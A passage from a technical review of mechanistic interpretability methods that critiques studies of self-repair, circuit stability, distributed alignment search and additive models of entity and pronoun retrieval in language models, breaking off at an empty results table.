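Fixing the attention patterns is a more serious limitation for the main example, because position and the pointer both work by determining which name a head attends to, and the graph holds that fixed. Ignoring signs also makes a feature that opposes the answer look like one that supports it. Braun and colleagues object more broadly that the functions in such substitutes have a different form from the network's own, which makes it difficult to relate an explanation of the substitute to the parameters that do the computation. Path shares from a graph are therefore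 best treated as hypotheses to test by intervening on the original model.

### Self-repair

When researchers remove a component, later components often make up for part of the loss. Wang and colleagues reported the first known case in 2022, in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found the same effect between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla and named it the Hydra effect.

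In GPT-2, removing the three heads that copy the right name lowered the logit gap by only 0.28, or 11%. Gong and colleagues found that the direct contribution of the eight backup heads meanwhile rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in ordinary text, using a million tokens and a Pythia model with a billion parameters. They calculated

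self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly adds 2 to the right logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.5, self-repair is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Each head was measured on the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was imperfect, so removing them still caused a small but noticeable change.

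Part of the effect comes from rescaling. Removing a head can shrink the final hidden state, and the model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every other contribution. Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that normally counteract an earlier head's contribution and do so less when that head is removed. They thought the effect was unlikely to have a single explanation.

Attention heads can oppose each other in the same way. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) reports that two heads account for 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2's name-completion task. The same two heads lowered the logit of "Google" in the iPhone experiments. They suppress a token that the model already favours, so they suppress less when the copying heads are removed. The other backup heads use a different mechanism.

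Ahmad and colleagues argue that this kind of opposition explains self-repair more generally. They varied the dose to the one or two neurons most responsible for a true-or-false answer and measured the contributions of later components. Of 81 components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the dose, and 52 of these opposed the main neurons. A straight line fitted at three doses predicted most of the variation at two doses in between. This counts against the idea that a backup stays inactive until the main component fails.

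It is less convincing as a complete theory. The held-out doses lay between the fitted ones, so another smooth curve might fit equally well. The researchers also selected components associated with words for truth and falsehood, and studied only one kind of answer. On GPT-2's name-completion task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern. Where they checked rescaling, it explained at most 4.5% of the effect, so the importance of rescaling may depend on the model or the intervention.

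For someone who plans to delete the component, the loss on removal is still the right figure, but it underestimates how much the component contributes in a normal run. There are several ways to correct it:

- **Freeze the backups.** Gong and colleagues removed the three copying heads while holding the eight backup heads at their normal outputs. The gap fell by a further 0.57, which brings the total loss from 0.28 to 0.85, or three times the original estimate.
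- **Freeze the rescaling.** Using the scale factors from the normal run removes that source of compensation.
- **Remove the backups too.** This measures the joint effect of the whole group, which is the relevant weight if the heads are copies of one mechanism.
- **Make the mechanisms favour different answers.** The earlier test with three clauses does this.

The first and third remedies require a list of backups. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can fail to find a backup, because a fully inactive backup can look the same as an irrelevant component. They measure each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, and look for the largest increase. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method using only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss caused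 similar damage did not reveal the backups.

The evidence from other tasks is weaker. Across four groups of mechanisms, the method's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.12 with the repair each head carried out. A researcher can use the method to find candidate heads, but still needs to freeze those heads and measure the further loss.

### Influence on the output and effect on the loss

A mechanism can strongly influence a model's output without improving its predictions. Turner and colleagues separate the two for individual connections in their one-layer model. A connection's effectiveness is how much it changes the output probabilities. Its helpfulness is how much the loss, or prediction error, rises when they remove it. Removing a harmful connection lowers the loss, so its helpfulness is negative.

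They estimate effectiveness as

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a)

Here a is the vector of amounts the connection adds to each token's logit, and the variance weights each token by its output probability p. Adding 3 to the logit of a token with a probability of 50% gives ½ × 0.25 × 9 = 1.125. Adding 3 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.01% gives about 0.00045. Adding 3 to every logit gives zero, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

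In the "ACETYLCHOLINE" example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" pushed the model towards predicting "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training data. Other paths kept "utions" improbable, so this connection was only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN". Its small influence always made the prediction worse.

Across the whole model, the most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 (the final training loss was about 3.33). The model has only 2.9 million parameters, so these proportions may not apply to larger models. Measuring helpfulness takes a lot of computation even at this size.

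A mechanism's estimated weight depends on how its effect is measured. Suppose a model chooses between Ann and Pete, each the right answer on half of the prompts, and a mechanism always adds 2 to Ann's logit. It raises Ann's probability from 50% to 88%, but it also raises the average loss from 0.69 to 1.13, because the model now gives the right answer a probability of only 12% on half of the prompts. A weight based on how much the output changes would be high, while one based on the average change in the logit gap between the right and wrong answers would be zero, because the increases when Ann is right cancel the decreases when Pete is right.

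Whether a mechanism helps also depends on the inputs. Tigges and colleagues report that copy-suppressing heads reduced performance in the original GPT-2 circuit, where they lowered the right name's score, but improved it in Pythia models, where they lowered the wrong name's score. A mechanism that reduces performance on a narrow test may not do so on the texts for which training developed it.

### Sampling error and the uncertainty of a weight

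A reported weight usually comes from a sample of prompts, and another sample would give a different figure. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, and it often exceeded the mean when they used a common gradient approximation instead.

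This variation doesn't by itself make an average unreliable. If the standard deviation is half of the mean, 100 independent prompts give a standard error of

0.5 / √100 = 0.05

or 5% of the mean. A circuit search is less stable because it keeps only the connections that score above a cut-off, so small errors change which ones it selects. Méloux and colleagues redrew their datasets 100 times, sampling prompts with replacement (a procedure known as bootstrapping), and repeated the search each time. Two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of their combined connections on average, over three models and three tasks. The settings of the search mattered as well. In one Llama model from 2024, some combinations of settings gave circuits that shared less than 10% of their connections with a typical one.

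Weights for a set of components chosen in advance should therefore be more stable than the circuits. If researchers choose components for their large effects on certain prompts, they should estimate the weights on different prompts. Otherwise the estimates will tend to be too high, because the selection favours components whose effects happened to be large on the original prompts.

Some of the instability is avoidable. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) improved the gradient approximation in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, and their circuits changed less, or at least no more, when they drew new prompts. But they found different circuits for different sentence templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, circuits from two groups of templates shared almost no connections. More prompts from one template would reduce the statistical error without showing whether the weight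 applies to another template.

Wu and colleagues point out that ratios can also mislead when the total effect is small. If the total effect on one prompt is only 0.1 logits and a component's effect is 0.3, the component's share is 300%, and a few such prompts can dominate an average. Adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing avoids this.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes guarantees that a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the dataset, but most published circuits have no such guarantee. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 bootstrap samples and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 80%. To get an interval for a weight by the same procedure, the researcher redraws the prompts repeatedly, recalculates the weight each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the data also determined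 which components to include, each repetition should select them again.

This interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of prompts. To use invented figures, a researcher might report that position has a weight of 62%, with an interval from 57% to 67%, and that other reasonable replacements and templates gave values from 45% to 75%. The second range better shows how much the estimate depends on the experiment, and averaging the two ranges would hide that.

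## Estimating weights by fitting a model that combines the mechanisms

A researcher can write a single causal model that contains every proposed mechanism, fit it to the results of many interventions, and take the weights from the fitted model, rather than removing one set of components at a time. The model can describe a mixture, by using one mechanism for each input, or a blend, by adding the influences of all of them.

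### Choosing one causal model for each input

Suppose a causal model has an interchange intervention accuracy of 70%, meaning 70% of swaps have the result it predicts. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, point out that this figure is hard to interpret, because the causal model could be mostly right or a misleading account of the whole network. They propose combining several causal models of the same task and assigning each input to one of them.

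For a network that adds three numbers, X, Y and Z, a combined model might have these rules:

- If X is 3 or less, add X and Y first, then add Z.
- If X is 4, 5 or 6, add Y and Z first, then add X.
- If X is more than 6, add all three at once.

For each input, only the variables of the chosen causal model have values. The model that adds all three numbers at once, which Pîslar and colleagues call the trivial model, specifies no intermediate steps. It therefore fits any network that does the task, and an input assigned to it is effectively unexplained.

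### Distributed alignment search

To test whether a network adds X and Y first, a researcher has to find where it stores X + Y. No single neuron may hold this sum. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that should output "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden units:

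unit 1 = 0.94 × first input − 0.34 × second input
unit 2 = 0.34 × first input + 0.94 × second input

The network outputs "true" when the units sum to more than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so every answer is right. But if we run the network on (0, 1) and replace unit 1's value with its value from a run on (1, 1), the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the output is "false", whereas a causal model with one variable per input predicts "true".

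The two units are simply the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back recovers the inputs:

axis 1 = 0.94 × unit 1 + 0.34 × unit 2 = first input
axis 2 = −0.34 × unit 1 + 0.94 × unit 2 = second input

If we swap axis 1 instead of unit 1 and then undo the rotation, the network outputs "true", as predicted.

In a language model, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search learns it as follows:

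1. Choose a variable in the causal model, a layer of the network, and a number of axes, k.
2. Run the network on an original and a counterfactual input, and swap the values on those axes.
3. Compare the network's output with the causal model's prediction for the same swap.
4. Adjust the axes by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch, without changing the network itself.

The swap in step 2 is

new h = h + Rᵀ(Rh′ − Rh)

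where h is the hidden state on the original input, h′ is the hidden state on the counterfactual input, and the k rows of R are the axes.

The restriction to rotations is important because the non-linear maps of Sutter and colleagues easily fitted untrained networks. A perfect score with a rotation can also mislead. Geiger and colleagues studied a network that judged whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". They found axes that matched a variable for entailment perfectly, but these axes held the identities of the two words, not the relation between them.

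### Adding three numbers in GPT-2

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They then tested causal models that differ in which numbers they add first. Suppose the original input is 4 + 2 + 8 and the counterfactual input is 3 + 9 + 7. If the network stores the sum of the first two numbers, X + Y, then replacing the original sum, 6, with the counterfactual sum, 12, should make the output 12 + 8 = 20.

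Up to layer 4, each of the three numbers could be located separately, so the network had not yet added any of them. At layer 11, only the total could be located. In the layers between, every causal model except the trivial one was only partly accurate. X + Y fitted better than X + Z or Y + Z, probably because the network cannot yet use Z when it processes Y.

To find out which inputs each causal model explains at layer 7, Pîslar and colleagues tested every pair of the 1,000 possible inputs in both directions. A pair scored 1 if both swaps had the predicted result, 0.5 if one did, and 0 if neither did. The faithfulness of a group of inputs is the average score of its pairs. Their search looks for the largest group on which any of the causal models reaches a chosen faithfulness, assigns the group to that causal model, and repeats this with the remaining inputs. Any inputs left over go to the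 trivial model. They define the strength of the combined model as

strength = 1 − share of inputs assigned to the trivial model

A stricter faithfulness threshold leaves more inputs unexplained, which lowers strength. In a small illustration with a threshold of 0.4, the search assigned five of eight inputs to one causal model, for a strength of about 62%. At layer 7 of the real network, combinations of causal models explained more inputs than single models at thresholds between 0.9 and 1, but not at 0.8.

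We should expect some improvement, because adding a second causal model can explain more inputs without losing any that the first explained. The size of the improvement is therefore more informative than whether there is one.

The share of inputs assigned to a causal model is an unreliable measure of its weight. An input may fit two causal models equally well, in which case the search assigns it to the one with the larger group. The faithfulness score also leaves out swaps between inputs in different groups, which are about half of all pairs if there are two groups of equal size. Most importantly, many of these causal models are stages of one calculation. If layer 7 has already added X and Y on some inputs but not on others, the network may be using the same mechanism at different speeds.

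### The Boolean task

In the study's other task, GPT-2 small had to evaluate expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". It could use either of two algorithms, working from the inside out or applying De Morgan's laws to rewrite the expression as "X or not Y". At layer 10, single causal models were perfectly faithful on at most 50% of the 64 possible inputs, while one combination reached 75% and another 88%.

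These figures are less impressive compared with a simple baseline in which swaps have no effect, so the network always keeps its original answer. That answer still agrees with a causal model whose variable is X whenever both inputs have the same value of X. The 32 inputs where X is true, 50% of the total, therefore form a perfectly faithful group. A second causal model could cover half of the remaining inputs in the same way, bringing the total to 75%. If each causal model gets only one group, only the 88% figure exceeds what ineffective swaps could achieve. The addition task is a stricter test, because ineffective swaps would be perfectly faithful on only 10% of inputs.

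Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, used a similar method and added a check on new inputs. After grouping the inputs, they trained a classifier to predict which group unseen inputs belonged to. In one test, GPT-2 small computed "(A and B) or C", and a location in layer 7 matched the final answer on about 78% of swaps. The matches were concentrated on inputs where "A and B" was false, so the answer was just C. The location apparently tracked only C. Partial accuracy can therefore mean that the hypothesis uses the wrong variable rather than that the network has a second mechanism.

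### Three ways to retrieve an entity

Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a model that adds the mechanisms together. They studied lists of facts such as "Ann loves ale", where each clause links a group of entities. To answer a question about the list, the language model might use the clause's place in the list (the positional mechanism), look up the queried word directly (the lexical mechanism) or follow a pointer to the answer (the reflexive mechanism).

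The following pair of prompts distinguishes all three:

| Prompt | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Clause 4 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Counterfactual | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

The researchers copied the hidden state at the final token of the counterfactual into the original. If the state carries the position "clause 2", the model should output "jam". If it carries the queried word, "Ann", the output should be "ale", which Ann loves in the original. If it carries a pointer to "pie", the output should be "pie". If the copied state has no effect, the output should stay "tea".

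"Pie" is also the correct answer to the counterfactual, so the copied state might contain the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a counterfactual whose answer, "cod", does not appear in the original prompt. When they patched the layer used in their main experiments, the model did not answer "cod", as expected if the state held a pointer with nothing to point to. When they patched one layer later, it answered "cod". The model can therefore give an answer that is missing from the prompt, so an inability to do so does not explain the result at the earlier layer.

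The tests covered nine 2024 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, position almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to a middle group, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers.

The other two mechanisms had more influence in the middle of the list. The reflexive mechanism mattered more when the requested entity came first in its clause, the lexical mechanism mattered more when it came last, and both contributed when it came between two others. This is expected, because a direct look-up cannot work when the answer comes before the queried word.

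The 20% figure probably underestimates position's influence. It counts only answers from the exact group that position pointed to, but many of the answers that matched none of the three predictions came from nearby groups. Position appears to become imprecise in the middle of a list but still has some influence there.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern in the smallest of these models, Gemma 2 2B, on lists of ten groups. The positional hypothesis held for only 24% of input pairs overall. It worked well when the question was about one of the first three groups or the last one, but failed for the six in between. A classifier that used only the group's place in the list selected inputs on which the hypothesis was 90% accurate, and one that used sparse autoencoder features selected inputs on which it was 98% accurate. Place in the list therefore explains most of the pattern but not all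 of it.

### An equation that adds the three mechanisms

To predict the model's answers after patching, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the candidate answer in each group i a logit:

Y(i) = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] × 1(i = i_L) + w_ref[i_R] × 1(i = i_R)

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups to which the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point.

The positional term is a bell curve centred on group i_P, so it also raises the logits of nearby groups. One weight, w_pos, sets its overall size. The width of the curve depends on the place in a list of n groups:

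σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

The lexical term adds w_lex only to group i_L, since 1(i = i_L) is 1 for that group and 0 for the others. The reflexive term likewise adds its own weight only to group i_R. Each term has a separate weight for each place in the list.

An invented case with four groups shows how the terms combine. Position points to group 2, the lexical mechanism to group 1 and the reflexive mechanism to group 3:

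| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional term | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Lexical term | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reflexive term | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Logit | 2.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.125 |
| Probability | 0.226 | 0.137 | 0.615 | 0.021 |
| Probability without the reflexive term | 0.520 | 0.315 | 0.116 | 0.048 |

With all three terms, group 3 is the most probable answer. Removing the reflexive term lowers group 3's probability from 0.615 to 0.116 and makes group 1 the most probable. The largest remaining contribution is the 2 that the position term adds to group 2, but group 1 has a higher total because it receives 1.5 from the lexical term and 1 from the side of the position term's bell curve. A researcher who counted only top answers would attribute this result entirely to the lexical mechanism.

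### How well the equation fits

In a list of 20 groups, the three mechanisms can point to 20³ = 8,000 combinations of groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 interventions on Gemma 2 2B for each combination, or 1.2 million in all. For each intervention, they applied softmax to the logits of the 20 candidate answers, and they averaged the probabilities over the 150 runs for each combination. They fitted the equation to 70% of the 8,000 averaged distributions and divided the rest equally between validation and a final test.

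They measured the fit by Jensen–Shannon similarity. For a predicted distribution p, an observed distribution q and their average m = (p + q)/2, it is

similarity = 1 − ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) − ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Identical distributions score 1, and distributions with no overlap score 0. Distributions that partly overlap can score higher than one might expect. For example, if the model is certain of one of two answers, a prediction of 50% for each scores 0.69.

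These are the results for a task about musicians, where each group contains a person, a type of music and an instrument. The columns show the place of the requested entity within its group:

| Version of the equation | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
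| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Uniform guess | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full equation averages about 0.95. Position alone averages 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for a uniform guess. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use this comparison to reject the earlier view that models retrieve entities purely by position.

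But the 0.44 comes from a version that puts all of its probability on one group, which scores badly here because the observed probabilities are more spread out. The uniform guess's score of 0.50 is a sign of that spread, since it would score only about 0.15 if the language model always gave one of the 20 answers with certainty. When a bell curve replaces the single group, position alone scores about 0.76 on average. The results are therefore good evidence that position is imprecise and that the other mechanisms also matter, but not that position predicts less than a uniform guess does.

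Replacing the bell curve with the positional pattern measured in the model raised the scores only slightly, to between 0.96 and 0.98. So adding the three influences describes the patched model well on average.

In another task, about objects in boxes, the researchers lengthened the text by inserting filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, up to 500 tokens at a time. The balance between the mechanisms stayed much the same at first, even when the text was ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, while positional answers and answers from nearby groups became slightly more common. At 10,000 tokens, positional information had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group.

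They suggest that the weaker lexical mechanism and the noisier positional one may together help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts. In the original pattern, though, the number of groups mattered more than length. When they padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-group list, the results changed only a little.

### From a good fit to a weight

The obvious way to get weights from these results is to see how much the fit falls when each term is removed:

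| Term removed | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Lexical | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Reflexive | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The lexical and reflexive rows agree with the patching results. But these numbers measure how much worse the equation predicts the model, not how much each mechanism adds to a logit. They are also averages over the whole list, including the first and last groups, where position is strongest. That is why position can have the largest weight here but determine only about 20% of answers in the middle of the list.

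Another problem is that a term's Shapley value for the fit can depend partly on how the researchers fitted the reduced versions of the equation. We can calculate Shapley values because the study reports a score for every combination of terms. When the requested entity comes last, they are 0.34 for position, 0.17 for the lexical term and −0.06 for the reflexive term. The reflexive value is negative because that term alone scored 0.20, far below the uniform guess, not because the reflexive mechanism opposes the right answer. A reflexive weight of zero would have matched the uniform guess, so 0.20 cannot be the best possible fit for that term.

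A larger concern is that the equation has no interaction terms, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed interactions. When the lexical mechanism pointed near the group favoured by the positional mechanism, the lexical contribution grew and the positional one shrank. When it pointed near the group favoured by the reflexive mechanism, the lexical contribution shrank. In the equation, w_lex depends only on i_L, so it can represent only the average of these effects. The equation can still fit well overall, because in most of the 8,000 combinations the mechanisms point to groups that are far apart.

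In an ordinary prompt, such as one that says Tim loves tea and then asks what he loves, all three mechanisms point to "tea". Only 20 of the 8,000 combinations have all three pointing to the same group, so the fit depends almost entirely on prompts constructed to make the mechanisms disagree. Using the equation for ordinary prompts assumes that the weights stay the same when the mechanisms agree. But the interactions appeared when the mechanisms pointed to nearby groups. Pointing to the same group is the extreme case of this, so the assumption is least safe for ordinary prompts, which are the ones we care about most.

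Suppose that it holds anyway, and that all three mechanisms in the invented example point to group 2. Group 2's logit would be 2 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 6, and its probability about 98%. Without the reflexive term, the probability would still be about 83%, so removing that term wouldn't change the answer, although it does when the mechanisms disagree.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested some cases where mechanisms agree. In one experiment they made the positional mechanism point to the same group as the reflexive mechanism, and in another to the same group as the lexical mechanism. The model consistently gave the answer both mechanisms pointed to. This supports the view that they reinforce each other, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. To estimate that, a researcher would have to disable one mechanism at a time on such inputs and measure the logit gap.

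The equation also has about 44 free parameters: one weight for position, 20 each for the lexical and reflexive terms, and three for the width of the bell curve. Simple overfitting is unlikely, because the researchers fitted these parameters to 5,600 distributions and scored the equation on combinations they had held back. But the held-back combinations used the same 20 places in the list, and each lexical weight was fitted to about 280 distributions. Good scores therefore do not show that the weights apply to longer lists, for which the equation would need new parameters.

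Two models can also have the same mechanisms with different weights. On the same task, the equation fitted Qwen 2.5 7B about as well as Gemma 2 2B, with scores between 0.92 and 0.94. But when the requested entity came first, removing the reflexive term lowered the score by only 0.08 in Qwen and by 0.26 in Gemma. Training can change the weights too. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that after training only on text, a model retrieved items almost entirely by position, and that adding noise during training increased its use of a symbolic mechanism.

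Finally, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged the probabilities over 150 interventions before fitting, their equation cannot separate a blend from a mixture.

*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) uses the same kind of patching but keeps the individual answers. It counts how often the answer matches each mechanism and calculates

positional ratio = positional answers / (lexical answers + reflexive answers)

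If 100 prompts gave 40 positional, 30 lexical and 20 reflexive answers, the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive answers combined would be 40/50 = 0.8. The ratio excludes the other 10 answers. If they all came from groups next to the one that position favoured, counting them as positional would raise the ratio to 1. This measure does not depend on an equation, but it misses the influence of an imprecise mechanism, which the bell curve can include.

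*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies the same approach to mechanisms that have little to do with lists. It defines causal models for three possible influences on a model's choice of pronoun.

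## Three estimates of what drives pronoun choice

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, by Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, uses three methods to weigh the same three mechanisms, and the results disagree about one of them. The model's task is to fill the gap in a text like this:

"The technician said they were tired. The customer was cheerful, as she had slept well. The technician said that ___ had finished the repair."

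Three mechanisms could supply the pronoun:

- Binding retrieves the pronoun that the text uses for the technician, "they", which is the right answer.
- Recency repeats the last pronoun in the text, "she".
- Stereotype supplies the pronoun that the model associates with the occupation, here "he". Trinley and colleagues identified it by giving each model the final sentence without the earlier ones.

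The sentence about the customer is a distractor. In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) found that one distractor lowered models' accuracy by 34 percentage points on average, while people almost never make mistakes on such texts. Trinley and colleagues studied ten models from 2024 and early 2025, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. With one distractor, the models chose the right pronoun between 43% and 82% of the time.

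### Searching for each mechanism in the hidden state

The first method is a version of distributed alignment search, in which the researcher normally has to choose k, the number of axes to swap, in advance. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless distributed alignment search, which learns k together with the rotation. It gives each axis i a mask between 0 and 1:

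mask(i) = sigmoid((i − b₀)/β) × sigmoid((b₁ − i)/β)
new h = h + Rᵀ[mask × (Rh′ − Rh)]

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the mask is close to 1 between the boundaries b₀ and b₁ and close to 0 outside them. If the boundaries are 0 and 100 and β is 10, the mask is 0.73 for axis 90 and 0.27 for axis 110, so the swap copies part of the value on each. This lets gradient descent move the boundaries gradually. By the end of training, β is close to zero, and the swap copies all of the value on axis 90 and none of the value on axis 110.

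Wu and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, using a task in which it judged whether a price lay between two limits. A causal model that compared the price with one limit reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.90, and one that compared it with both reached 0.86. But two hypotheses that the researchers rejected still reached 0.70 and 0.72, and the method scored up to 0.69 on an untrained network, though that score fell to zero on new prompts. An accuracy of about 0.7 is therefore weak evidence without such checks.

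For pronouns, Trinley and colleagues built three datasets of 14,400 examples each. In each dataset, two mechanisms predict the same pronoun for the counterfactual input and the third predicts a different one. These are the accuracies for each mechanism on the dataset meant to isolate it:

| Model | Binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
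| OLMo 2 7B | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Trinley and colleagues conclude that all three mechanisms are causally active in every model. The higher scores support this, but the study reports no scores for random rotations or untrained networks, so scores of 0.52 or 0.38 are hard to interpret. The datasets also separate the mechanisms imperfectly. The mechanism a dataset was meant to isolate scored highest in only 10 of the 18 cases.

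One possible reason is that the counterfactual inputs printed in the paper contain only one pronoun, so the bound pronoun is also the most recent one. The paper's label for recency seems to come from the distractor in the original input. If the full datasets follow this pattern, a swap that changes nothing would count as evidence for recency whenever the model had already chosen the distractor's pronoun.

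The researchers tested whether the three subspaces were distinct by freezing each rotation and scoring it on all three datasets. Across the six models, the scores of the binding and stereotype rotations differed by only 8 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for binding and recency. In Gemma 2 9B, the recency rotation scored 0.99 on the recency dataset, 0.12 on the binding dataset and 0 on the stereotype dataset.

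This suggests that binding and stereotype use overlapping parts of the hidden state, though the angle between the subspaces would be more direct evidence than similar scores. They can still be two mechanisms, because binding depends on the pronoun in the text and stereotype depends on the occupation. Their location in the network is less clear, because for OLMo 2 7B one table in the paper places the mechanisms in layers 14 and 16 and another places them in layers 0, 6 and 8.

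### Fitting an equation to the pronoun probabilities

For the second estimate, Trinley and colleagues copied whole hidden states between prompts, without a learned rotation, and recorded the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". They then fitted an equation of the same additive form as the one for entities in lists:

logit(a) = w_bind × 1(a = g) + w_rec[r] × 1(a = r) + w_ster[s] × 1(a = s)

Here g, r and s are the pronouns that binding, recency and stereotype predict. The scores below are Jensen–Shannon similarities over the ten models:

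| Version of the equation | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.963 | 0.915–0.995 |
| Without binding | 0.961 | 0.915–0.994 |
| Without recency | 0.947 | 0.871–0.991 |
| Without stereotype | 0.943 | 0.859–0.987 |
| Stereotype alone | 0.938 | 0.870–0.991 |
| Recency alone | 0.937 | 0.856–0.985 |
| Binding alone | 0.891 | 0.700–0.980 |

Removing both recency and stereotype, which leaves only binding, gave the worst fit in eight of the ten models. Trinley and colleagues conclude that models rely mainly on these two heuristics, and that binding contributes little and sometimes adds noise.

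The study also describes the full equation as predicting 91% to 99.5% of the models' behaviour, but these figures are similarity scores, not shares of behaviour. If a model gives the three pronouns probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, a guess of one third for each already scores 0.94. The study doesn't report the score of such a guess, so readers can't tell how much of the 0.963 comes from the mechanisms.

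In OLMo 2 13B, the full equation scored 0.953, below both the version without binding (0.975) and binding alone (0.959). The full equation reduces to either of these when the weights on the omitted terms are zero, so its best possible score on the same data is at least 0.975. Either the fitting procedure stopped too early or the scores come from different data, which is a simpler explanation than the finding that binding adds noise. The shortfall of 0.022 is larger than the average loss from removing recency (0.016) or stereotype (0.019), so small differences in this table are not reliable.

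The comparison also favours the two heuristics, recency and stereotype, because each has one weight per pronoun, while binding has a single weight for all pronouns. Suppose binding adds 4 to the logit of the bound pronoun when it is "he", but only 1 when it is "they". A single weight cannot fit both effects, and the other terms may absorb part of the difference. A fairer test would give all three mechanisms the same number of weights.

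OLMo 2 1B and Qwen 2.5 7B prefer "he" for virtually every occupation, so in those models the stereotype term only measures a general preference for "he". Without context, OLMo 2 7B prefers "she" for nearly every occupation, but with a distractor it is right 99% of the time when the answer is "he" and only 33% of the time when it is "she". Its default pronoun seems to change when text precedes the gap, and a stereotype measured without that text would not reflect this change.

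### Removing the heads that copy

The third estimate builds on *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025), which argues that models copy text by two routes. Token induction heads attend to the next token to be copied and reproduce it exactly. Concept induction heads attend to the end of a multi-token word and carry over its meaning.

To find the concept heads, Feucht and colleagues gave models texts that repeat a word such as "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They patched each head's output at the position just before the repeated word and measured the probability of the word's second token, "ax", one step later. A head that raises this probability is probably carrying the whole word, since a head that copies one token at a time would raise only the probability of "w".

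They then ablated each group of heads in Llama 2 7B (2023). Without its token heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate words. Without its concept heads, it became worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. It could copy ordinary English words in both cases, because either group is enough for that. With its 32 strongest token heads ablated, the model paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat. Two newer models gave similar results, but the results for a Pythia model's token heads were less clear.

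Trinley and colleagues propose that binding and stereotype use the concept route, while recency uses the token route. On the concept route, the model would retrieve an occupation and its pronoun as one unit. This is plausible, but Feucht and colleagues found that the two routes were less separate for single-token words, and all three pronouns are single tokens.

To find the heads for each route, Trinley and colleagues patched head outputs between prompts that had the same sentences in a different order. They then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero on 50 new prompts per route:

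| Model | Concept heads removed | Accuracy before and after | Token heads removed | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
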